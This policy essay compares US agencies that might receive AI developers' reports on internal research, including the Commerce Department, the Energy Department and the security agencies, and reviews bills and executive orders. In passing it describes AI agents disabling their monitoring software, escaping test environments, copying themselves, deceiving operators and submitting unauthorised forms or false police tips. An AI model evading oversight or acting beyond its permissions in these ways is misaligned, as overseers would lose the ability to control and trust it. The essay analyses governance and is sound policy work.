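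The order seems to have been based on information from Amazon. According to an article that Rep. Sam Liccardo's office republished, Amazon had told the government that its researchers might have found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. On 26 June a second letter exempted some "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The department ended the controls on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026), and Anthropic restored access the next day.

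The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular activity requires a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. It doesn't publish the letters, and it had never before used one to deny a product to every foreigner in the world.

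The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also treated remote use of the model as an export, although BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS did not yet have it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Because the department withdrew the order after 18 days, the courts may never rule on its legal basis.

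The episode showed that Commerce could act quickly, since two models went offline within hours, but it gave little evidence of good judgement. Commerce gave no public reasons, and four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask what risk he had seen. CAISI's own tests had apparently made little difference. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that the country could now stop a model but had no clear answer on who should decide, or on what evidence. The Georgetown researcher Helen Toner told Axios that it would be better to assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. With records from such assessments, officials could have compared Amazon's claim with what they already knew about the model.

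Export controls are also poorly suited to regulating internal research. The June letter would have let an American engineer at Anthropic keep using Mythos to develop its successor but barred a Canadian colleague from doing so. The danger of AI systems doing research with too little supervision does not depend on the engineer's nationality. If a quarterly filing revealed such a danger, BIS could use export controls to hinder the work, but it would need a different power to stop it.

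### Anthropic's draft bill

A draft bill that Anthropic showed to congressional offices would supply that power, under strict conditions. Politico obtained the draft, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises Politico's report of 16 October 2026. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models, and would have to tell the department about any imminent danger within 72 hours. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* says developers would report critical safety incidents directly to Commerce.

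To halt a model, Commerce would have to ask a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., and show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

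Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, stressed that a judge could halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its public release. The blogger thezvi includes his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, which harshly criticizes the draft but calls this change a big improvement. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) also credits the draft with addressing automated AI R&D and models that escape containment.

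Hashim objects that the power would be very hard to use. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft does not also require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in operation. Commerce could never set standards for the evaluators or define a safe model, so it might read incident reports for years and learn which safeguards fail, but have no authority to require better ones.

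Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the leaked Anthropic draft bill "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026 that would also put Commerce in charge. He acknowledged that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit rulemaking and emergency powers if they didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. Thezvi, who reproduces these comments in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that some mistakes with advanced AI would be irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards.

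The draft probably would not have spared Anthropic the events of June. Cimino said that it would not replace export controls, so BIS could presumably still have sent its letter, and no judge would have had to approve it in advance. Anthropic has since promised to revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, is reworking that bill to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues. If the new version of the FRONTIER Act keeps Commerce in charge, it would come closer than either Moran's bill or Biden's order to having the department receive reports on internal research.

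### Candour when the recipient can block the product

Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, asked whether a laboratory that found a dangerous capability in its model would disclose it publicly, notify the government in confidence, or quietly patch the problem before release. The answer depends partly on what the government can do with the information. Suppose a developer's research agents disable part of the software that monitors them, and engineers repair it within a day. If BIS can both read the company's report and cut off the model's foreign users, the company's lawyers will be tempted to describe the incident as a configuration error that staff promptly corrected. That description could be literally true, but BIS would learn almost nothing from it.

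The June order doesn't prove that this would happen, since Amazon supplied the warning and Anthropic was not punished for a report of its own. But it showed developers how much unwelcome information could harm them and how little notice they would get.

The reply is that reports change little unless the body receiving them has the power to act. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology has argued that the risks will remain without interventions that "actually change the incentives that companies face", as quoted in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, another developer announced that it had previewed its next models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners. This was probably OpenAI, since Transformer reports that the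 administration delayed and then approved its GPT-5.6. Fear of a similar letter may have encouraged this openness, although an executive order had already invited such cooperation on 2 June. In any case, the developer needed the government's goodwill to release its product. The same pressure would be weaker on a company that only uses a model internally, because it has no release to protect.

Inspection powers can make up for some of the lost candour. Under Moran's bill, Commerce could demand the records behind a report, so a company that reported a serious event as a configuration error would risk discovery. This works best for computing logs and test results, and badly for an engineer's doubts about a safeguard, which may not be written down.

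Companies are less candid largely because they cannot predict how the government will use its powers. The August 2026 blueprint would reduce this uncertainty by limiting emergency orders to 72 hours unless a court approves them. A developer that knew the legal test and knew a judge would soon review the decision would have less reason to hide an ordinary failure than one that feared a private letter without published reasons. If Congress chose Commerce to receive the reports, it could apply the same limit to any export-control order that relied on a company's own report. Congress would then need to narrow the wording of Moran's exception for national security.

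## The case for the Department of Energy and its national laboratories

The Commerce Department exists largely to help American business grow, an awkward purpose for an agency that may have to restrain an AI company. For this reason, some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving CAISI out of Commerce and into another department. Two people familiar with the talks told Transformer that the members had discussed Energy, State and War (the renamed Defense Department). Energy already had national-security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

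Congress does not appear close to moving CAISI to the Energy Department. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced H.R. 9363, a bill that would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would give CAISI $20 million a year and order a study of moving it out of NIST, but only to another part of Commerce. An earlier House draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST but kept it within Commerce, as Transformer explains. That draft also gave the Energy Department a share in a testbed for AI systems and in setting international standards, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Zoe Lofgren, the California Democrat who is poised to chair the committee in January, supports more money for CAISI. But she also plans to investigate the Energy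 Department's cuts to research grants in Democratic-leaning states, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, so she may be reluctant to give the department's present leaders new power.

### What the department would bring

The department is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons through the semi-autonomous National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), and it owns 17 national laboratories. Its staff have decades of practice protecting information that could help someone build a bomb, and it has its own system of security clearances. From the start, it could store confidential filings in guarded buildings and have cleared staff read them there, while CAISI would have to expand or borrow such facilities.

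The department also has a great deal of computing power. According to a 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress, it has over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and for decades has led the building of the country's best supercomputers, some of them for classified work. The bill would have spent $2.4 billion a year for five years on an AI programme within the department, including work on evaluating AI risks, but it never became law (AGORA, *Department of Energy AI Act*, 2024).

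The supercomputers matter because the quarterly filings in the August 2026 blueprint centre on computing power. The laboratories divide their machines among many research teams and track how much each one uses. Someone who has run such a system would know what the logs record and how a company might misclassify a job. That experience is a better qualification for reading the filings than the knowledge of warheads that the department's supporters tend to mention first.

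### How a contractor's laboratory differs from a federal office

CAISI is a federal office whose permanent staff are civil servants. The Energy Department owns its laboratories, but universities, companies and non-profit groups run all except one of them under contract. A scientist at Lawrence Livermore or Los Alamos therefore works for the contractor. The department sets the laboratory's tasks, pays its costs and oversees its performance.

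This lets a laboratory offer salaries outside the civil-service pay scale and hire without going through federal recruitment. At a House hearing in July 2026, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested that they come to government for "tours of duty" (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). A laboratory could arrange these more easily than CAISI, whose budget that year was $10 million. A laboratory still couldn't match what a leading AI company pays, and the Energy Department covers its salaries only if it accepts them as reasonable. Americans for Responsible Innovation had this flexibility in mind when it suggested that one body with a laboratory's hiring powers could examine developers.

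A laboratory's status as a contractor complicates its access to developers' secrets. Federal procurement rules allow laboratories of this kind to see sensitive and proprietary data that ordinary contractors can't, and in return require them to act in the public interest and avoid conflicts of interest. But the law that makes it a crime for federal employees to leak trade secrets they learn at work generally doesn't cover a contractor's staff. A developer would have to rely on the laboratory's contract, its confidentiality agreements and, for classified material, the secrecy laws. If Congress chose a laboratory to read the filings, it could close this gap by extending the criminal penalty to everyone who handles them.

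Conflicts of interest raise a similar problem. The federal law that makes it a crime for officials to work on matters in which they have a financial stake doesn't cover a contractor's employees either, so the laboratory's own rules would have to stop a scientist from examining a company whose shares she owned. Institutions may have conflicts too. A university that helps run a laboratory might also take research money from a developer, and laboratories carry out joint and paid projects with private companies. These conflicts don't make a laboratory unfit to read the reports, but Congress would need to write disclosure and recusal rules for it like those that already apply to the staff of a federal office.

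A laboratory also can't do all of the recipient's work. Federal officials must make decisions such as whether to fine a company, though a contractor may advise them. The likely arrangement is therefore a small federal office that demands the reports and acts on them, with a laboratory team that reads them. In the invented example from the start, the laboratory might explain why human review fell, but a federal official would have to decide how to respond.

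### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is the main proposal to give the department this role. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. It would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to establish a programme for testing advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part once they took steps to start a training run.

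On request, a developer would have to give the Secretary whatever the programme needed. The bill lists what this may include:

- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- its weights
- the "interface engine" or other implementation
- detailed information on its training, architecture or other aspects

This bill would let the department take a copy of a company's model, including its weights and code, so the department could run the model itself. No other proposal described so far would let the recipient ask for so much. A quarterly filing, for example, only describes how a company uses its model.

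A developer that refused would owe at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no upper limit, whereas Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would cap its daily penalty at $2 million. Releasing a system without complying would be a separate violation. To comply, a developer would have to take part and hand over the information, but it wouldn't have to pass the tests. If the department found that a model deceived its operators in half of all trials, the developer would receive a formal report of the results and could release the model the next day.

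The programme would study many of the dangers that arise in internal research. Its tests would estimate how likely a system is to break its operators' rules, hide its abilities or resist being shut down. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress, and would then update the plan every year. The recommendation would be based partly on what the tests had shown about "automated AI development capabilities".

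Even so, the bill doesn't require developers to report on that research at regular intervals or to tell the department when something goes wrong, so the Secretary would have to know what to ask for. The list of materials concerns particular systems, so a request for a model's training logs would be easy to justify. A developer could more easily dispute a request for the share of the whole company's research that agents carried out, although the Secretary could cite the words "other aspects". The ban on release has a clearer gap. The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so a company that withheld information could still use the model internally, though it would face the daily fine.

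The bill provides for classified testing but has no section on protecting trade secrets, which would worry developers because they would depend on general law to protect their most valuable property. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blogger's commentary, points out that the bill also provides no new money, which would worry the department. The same commentary calls the programme a regulatory scheme in effect, because of the penalties, and predicts that it would grow into active regulation. The bill gives some support to this prediction, since it requires the Secretary to propose options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization", if superintelligence seems likely to arise. Because the same department would be drafting those options, companies will have their lawyers examine its requests for model weights closely.

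The bill has made little progress. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and the June 2026 copy of LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no later action. According to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, the committee postponed its work on AI legislation in July until September because senators couldn't agree on a package. By mid-September Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that industry-led evaluations were not enough. According to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before the November election, and President Trump dismissed the dangers as a hoax.

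Like Moran's bill, this one will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. The Democrats will then control both chambers, which may help Blumenthal if he reintroduces it. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes Hawley's promotion of a separate bill, which would make companies liable for harm from recklessly designed agents.

### What the department has tested so far

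The department's best-documented work with a developer concerns nuclear weapons. In April 2024 its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing whether people could use Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to obtain dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Firstpost reported that Anthropic had not disclosed any findings when the work became public in November 2024.

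In August 2025, Anthropic announced the result, a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a year of tests by NNSA staff before the two sides began to build safeguards together. NNSA drew up a list of warning signs, and Anthropic turned it into the classifier. To test it without reading real users' conversations, Anthropic generated more than 300 artificial prompts, and NNSA confirmed whether the classifier had sorted them correctly. The classifier reached 96% accuracy in testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), and Anthropic had begun to run it on a limited part of Claude's traffic. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that it could still flag innocent conversations.

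The nuclear work is good evidence that the department can work with a developer on a classified subject and produce something useful. But the most sensitive knowledge in that work belonged to the government, which had to decide how much of it a company could see. With reports on internal research, the developer owns the secrets, and the department must earn the developer's trust. The nuclear work doesn't show whether a company would be equally open about its own methods.

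The department has also begun testing AI systems for weaknesses outside the nuclear field. In April 2026 it announced Mjölnir, a testbed that Lawrence Livermore developed with the department's cybersecurity office. Electricity companies, equipment suppliers and researchers can upload a model, attack it, and measure how easily it leaks information or can be manipulated. The results let them compare models on the same terms, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. These tests require skill in machine learning, but they examine models proposed for use in the energy sector, not the research that produced them.

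### Nuclear expertise and AI research

Critics can fairly object that expertise in nuclear risks gives a physicist no special insight into AI agents rewriting a training program. The ATOMIC Act, a House bill of July 2026, fits the department's record much more closely than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does. The national laboratories would test advanced AI systems for nuclear risks, including whether they reveal sensitive information or evade their safeguards, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026) shows that NNSA would run the programme. KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* reports that it would cover only companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, and would protect their trade secrets.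 Those companies would have to provide secure access and technical information for the tests.

Supporters of the department can reply that the laboratories employ computer scientists as well as physicists, and could hire more of them on better terms than CAISI can. This is true, but it concerns what the department could become. NNSA led the world's demand for high-performance computing for 30 years, according to its head, Brandon Williams. He acknowledged in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* that industry now invests far more in AI and the government "can no longer set the pace". CAISI already has people who have worked on aligning models inside a leading company. The department would need to recruit or borrow such people before its computers and guarded buildings were of much use for reading reports on AI research.

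### The Genesis Mission

The department also builds AI and works with the companies that would report to it. It leads the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up science by combining the laboratories' supercomputers and data with AI. The department's web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024, since updated) describes the initiative's aim as securing "technological leadership in the age of artificial intelligence". In July 2026 Kratsios told the House Science Committee that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the initiative, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*.

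NNSA and the War Department plan to use AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of weapons components. In War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Williams describes a test vehicle, Aires Tide, that his scientists developed with generative AI and 3D printing at a fraction of the usual time and cost. NNSA also worked with Amazon Web Services, a large investor in Anthropic, on its first cloud system for secret nuclear data.

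The department would therefore have reasons to treat developers gently. It needs their technology for a programme that the White House wants to succeed, and a finding that one of their models was unsafe could delay its own projects. It could also use the reports for its own work. If a developer reported how its agents divide an experiment into hundreds of parallel runs and check one another's results, a laboratory team trying to automate the certification of weapons parts would find that very useful, even if the developer had disclosed the method only for oversight.

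Supporters can answer that a department that uses AI agents for its own research learns where human review fails, and will recognise the same failure in a company's report. They can also point out that Commerce promotes the industry too. Both points are reasonable, but the second shows only that moving CAISI from Commerce to Energy would replace one conflict of interest with another. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of the department, partly because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

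A separate office could reduce the problem. NNSA's weapons work depends on Genesis, which weakens the case for putting the office there despite the agency's partial independence. The law would have to put the people who read the reports in an office with no part in Genesis, forbid them to pass a developer's methods to the laboratories' AI projects, and let them report a danger to Congress without approval from the officials who run Genesis. Laboratory scientists who helped them would have to stay off Genesis projects with the same developer, which would exclude some of the people best able to understand the reports from helping to review them.

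## The case for intelligence, defence and cyber-defence agencies

Like the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon have cleared staff and classified networks. Since June 2026, the White House has given these agencies much of the new federal work on AI incidents. They also know more than a laboratory does about who is trying to steal American AI technology, and they have staff on duty at night who can respond to a report within hours.

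Suppose a developer reports that someone abroad has copied part of a model's weights from a research server. CAISI could explain what the model can do. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, might recognise the attacker's equipment from an earlier intrusion and warn other developers the same day. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, already directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to help the industry secure its data centres and advanced models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this help could include information sharing and joint testing.

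The national-security agencies would use a report in different ways, though people often speak of them as a single candidate. The Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies, and the NSA, which has the most technical skill among them, would search it for signs of foreign involvement. The Pentagon's research office, under Emil Michael, develops and buys technology for the armed forces, so it would also notice how well the model worked. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian body in the Department of Homeland Security, helps other agencies and infrastructure owners defend their networks. It would look first for computers that an AI agent had damaged. The NSA fits both the intelligence and defence categories, because its publications describe it as a member of the intelligence community and a combat support agency of the War Department.

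### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the order that gave the NSA its role. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting CISA and White House officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that an intelligence agency will therefore make the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

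The order also creates a voluntary framework. Developers can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The NSA can test a model already on sale without the developer's consent, but nothing in the order lets it demand an unreleased one. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, which is true only for models already on sale.

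Most internal research would fall outside this scheme. The 30 days are counted back from a planned release, so there is no date to count from when a developer keeps a model for its own use. The NSA classifies models by their skill at hacking, so the scheme might not cover a model that was excellent at designing training experiments but mediocre at hacking. Developers also do not have to describe what they use their models for. The scheme could still expand towards covering internal research without a new law, since the Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and safety tests.

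The service doubts that the agencies have the means to do all this. The order relies on money that Congress had already appropriated, and doesn't settle which organisation should do which part of the technical work. The service also warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems would give attackers a reason to break into those systems.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, six technology companies signed a one-page accord with the president. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee both. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the auditors and internal teams report to the board committee. The accord did not create a government recipient for these reports.

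Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Michael of the Pentagon; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating the developers. They answer to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Clayton chairs the group, but it is not an intelligence agency, and a report sent to it would not automatically enter the intelligence agencies' systems or come under their rules.

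The task force's first case was the visa applications that Anthropic's agents had filed. On 9 October it told AI companies to report and immediately remedy any rogue behaviour by their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over them. The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Michael received the job of building a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and other problems (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The same article reports that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

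The job is to design the reporting process, which doesn't make the Pentagon the recipient, and no office has been confirmed to receive the reports. Michael could report progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents by 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The task force has also asked the president's science advisers to study AI risks. One of the study's three subjects, "model control and accountability", is the closest the task force's announced work comes to internal research, but that work doesn't include periodic reports on automation.

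The task force has 120 days to finish its own report. If the period began with Trump's announcement, it ends on 1 February 2027. Stan counts from the adoption of the charter, which would move the deadline to 12 February.

### Whether developers must obey the October demand

The task force described reporting as a national-security duty and not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios report. It stated no penalty, and there is no known procedure for checking compliance. More importantly, the published accounts don't identify a law that creates the duty. A president can give orders to federal agencies, but he generally needs a statute to impose a new obligation on a private company. President Biden used the Defense Production Act to do this in 2023. Executive Order 14409 doesn't create the duty either, because it has no provision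 on incident reporting.

Kupor has said that enforcement will rest on existing criminal and civil law. The task force would work with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, and perhaps the Securities and Exchange Commission. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* cites legal experts who have doubts, saying that legislators did not write product-liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. These laws also mostly punish causing harm or deceiving people, and a company that says nothing about a failure may have done neither. If an agent escapes its test environment but the company's firewall stops it, there may be no victim to sue the company and no false statement to prosecute.

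As far as is known, the administration has issued nothing since then that supplies the missing law. A Justice Department memorandum of 13 October set up the department's own task force, which organises enforcement and serves as its main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The memorandum binds prosecutors but not developers, and the practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October are voluntary. Clayton has said that mandatory reporting is under consideration, but the administration had not announced any such requirement by mid-November, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

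The tone has also changed. In October the task force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". On 12 November, officials at its meeting urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, because fear of regulatory action might discourage companies from sharing what they know. This account comes from Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report that applies the idea to AI companies. CNA's account of the same meeting refers to protecting the operators of critical infrastructure, so it is unclear who would benefit. Either way, an agency can promise only its own restraint and cannot stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing.

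The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies that voluntarily share information about digital threats with one another or the government. Congress briefly extended it in September, and it was due to lapse in early December 2026. It would in any case be a poor fit for a report on how much of a company's research its AI agents perform, because that is not information about a threat to a network.

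A developer may still obey a demand that has no clear legal basis. The same administration took two of Anthropic's models offline in June with a private letter, which will have made every developer more wary of refusing. But a company will keep complying only while it fears the White House more than it fears disclosure.

### The joint practices, and how much speed is worth

The practices of 16 October are the most detailed federal guidance so far on what an incident report should contain. Before sending voluntary reports to CAISI and the NSA, a company should meet its legal duties, including filing any cyber-incident reports it owes to CISA. According to National Law Review, the voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which computers it compromised.

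The agencies also advise companies to keep the evidence an investigator would need, including the model's weights and intermediate versions, tamper-resistant logs, the agent's written reasoning, and the actions it attempted but the system rejected. People should verify the key facts, and a model from a different family should cross-check them. Before restarting the agents, the company might replay the incident to see whether its new controls would have caught it. A recipient with this material could reconstruct an escape step by step. In practice, the recipient might get much less, because the document doesn't cover legal privilege, and National Law Review advises companies to run their investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate to keep the results protected.

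Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that near-misses matter because a collection of them can show what nearly fails repeatedly, which a single accident cannot. Finding such patterns takes patience and people who understand how developers train and supervise agents. CAISI is a more obvious place for those people than an operations room at the NSA.

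The recent incidents also weaken the argument that these agencies should receive the reports because they can act quickly. A model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company did not notice for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm one that involved its Gemini model. These figures come from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, who has an interest in the market for detecting such incidents, though Hoefer also describes the Philadelphia delay. The ability to act within an hour is of little use when a warning arrives 72 days late. Fast agencies would be most useful during a theft or attack in progress, but such events would make up a small part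 of the proposed reports on internal research.

### CISA as a civilian alternative

CISA can act with some of the speed of the security agencies, but it does no secret work abroad. It already deals with companies whose networks have been attacked, and it can contact the owners of other systems that need the same fix. The victims needed this kind of help when Anthropic's agents submitted forms to the State Department and when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

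CISA can also build on an existing reporting law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Under that law, it has proposed that companies in critical sectors report a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Tech Jacks Solutions, a security vendor, tells its readers to prepare for these deadlines. The rules would cover an AI developer only if it fell within their definitions. Congress could ensure that they cover AI developers by naming them in the statute, which would be quicker than building a new reporting system.

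CISA's rules fit control incidents poorly because they treat a computer system as the victim, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem. In 2024 the agency held an exercise for more than 50 AI experts from government and industry on events that endanger an AI system or the information on it, SecurityWeek reported. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a set of NIST slides (Nelson, 2026), finds that an incident with AI as the target fits the working definition that NIST shares with CISA. But if an agent copies itself to another machine inside the developer's own network, no outsider has attacked anything, and the company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the event is not a cyber incident.

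NIST plans to revise its guidance and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A wider definition of an incident would let CISA accept a report of the escape in this example, but it still wouldn't cover a gradual fall in human review. CISA's experience with ransomware also gives it no special expertise in judging whether a developer's remaining checks are adequate.

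### Legal limits on intelligence work at home

The United States restricts what its intelligence agencies may do to Americans, and the rules usually treat a company incorporated in the country as an American. Executive Order 12333, the main set of rules for intelligence work since 1981, allows the agencies to collect and keep information about Americans only for listed purposes and under procedures that the Attorney General approves. A quarterly filing describes lawful research by an American company, so an intelligence agency has no obvious reason to receive it unless a foreign government is involved.

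Defenders of the NSA can answer that the same rules allow it to receive information that a company consents to share. The joint practices rely on this sort of arrangement, and the NSA has long exchanged warnings about foreign hackers with defence contractors. This argument works well for voluntary reports but less well for compulsory ones, because a company that faces a fine for not filing has not really consented. Congress would therefore need to authorise the NSA to hold compulsory reports and specify what it may do with them.

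Such a law would also have to address personal information in the reports. To explain why an agent misbehaved, a developer might attach a transcript that includes an employee's messages or a customer's documents. If the report went to the NSA, the agency could hold private correspondence that it would otherwise have needed legal authority to obtain. A civilian recipient could remove this material first and pass on only the part that pointed to a foreign attacker. This would take some hours, but the NSA would still get the information it is best able to use.

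### The Pentagon as a customer

The armed forces want to use the models they might help oversee. NSPM-11 directs the national-security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, and Michael's office exists to bring new technology into the military. The Pentagon would therefore have the same reasons as the Energy Department to be lenient with developers or borrow their methods. It might also use the reports to press a supplier for better terms.

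The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that such pressure is plausible. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic had refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence work. The label is meant mainly for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage military systems. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Michael, who now designs the reporting process, had argued the Pentagon's side in the dispute.

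With the designation, the Pentagon used a security power against a developer after a disagreement over the terms of use. This is not direct evidence of how it would treat a candid report, because the designation did not punish Anthropic for reporting anything. But if Michael's office had then held two years of reports on every occasion when Anthropic's agents had evaded their controls, it could readily have used them to argue that the company was an unreliable supplier. Anthropic would have had good reason to regret reporting candidly.

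There is some evidence that the quarrel did less damage than one might expect. The Decoder reported that in June Anthropic called Executive Order 14409 "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI", although the order gave a central role to an agency inside the same department. In October Anthropic itself told the government about the visa applications. But neither case involved a secret that only Anthropic knew. A company gives up nothing by praising a voluntary scheme, and the applications had reached a live government website, where officials might have found them anyway.

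A better reply from the Pentagon's supporters is that a customer suffers when the product fails. An army that relies on AI agents has a strong reason to find out whether they ignore instructions, and NSPM-11 requires the systems the military adopts to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The military could also require reports through its contracts, without waiting for Congress. But this would reach only developers that sell to it, and they could avoid reporting by giving up the sale. Sending the reports to the NSA instead would not remove the conflict, since the NSA's director also answers to the Secretary of War. CISA and the Director of National Intelligence are outside the department.

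### Secrecy towards the public and Congress

Another problem is that few people can check an agency's classified work. Under Executive Order 14409, the government shares the results of classified tests with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn that the NSA considers its model dangerous without learning exactly why. Independent researchers cannot check whether the tests measure the right thing. If the NSA also read the reports on internal research, a mistake in its analysis could go unnoticed for years.

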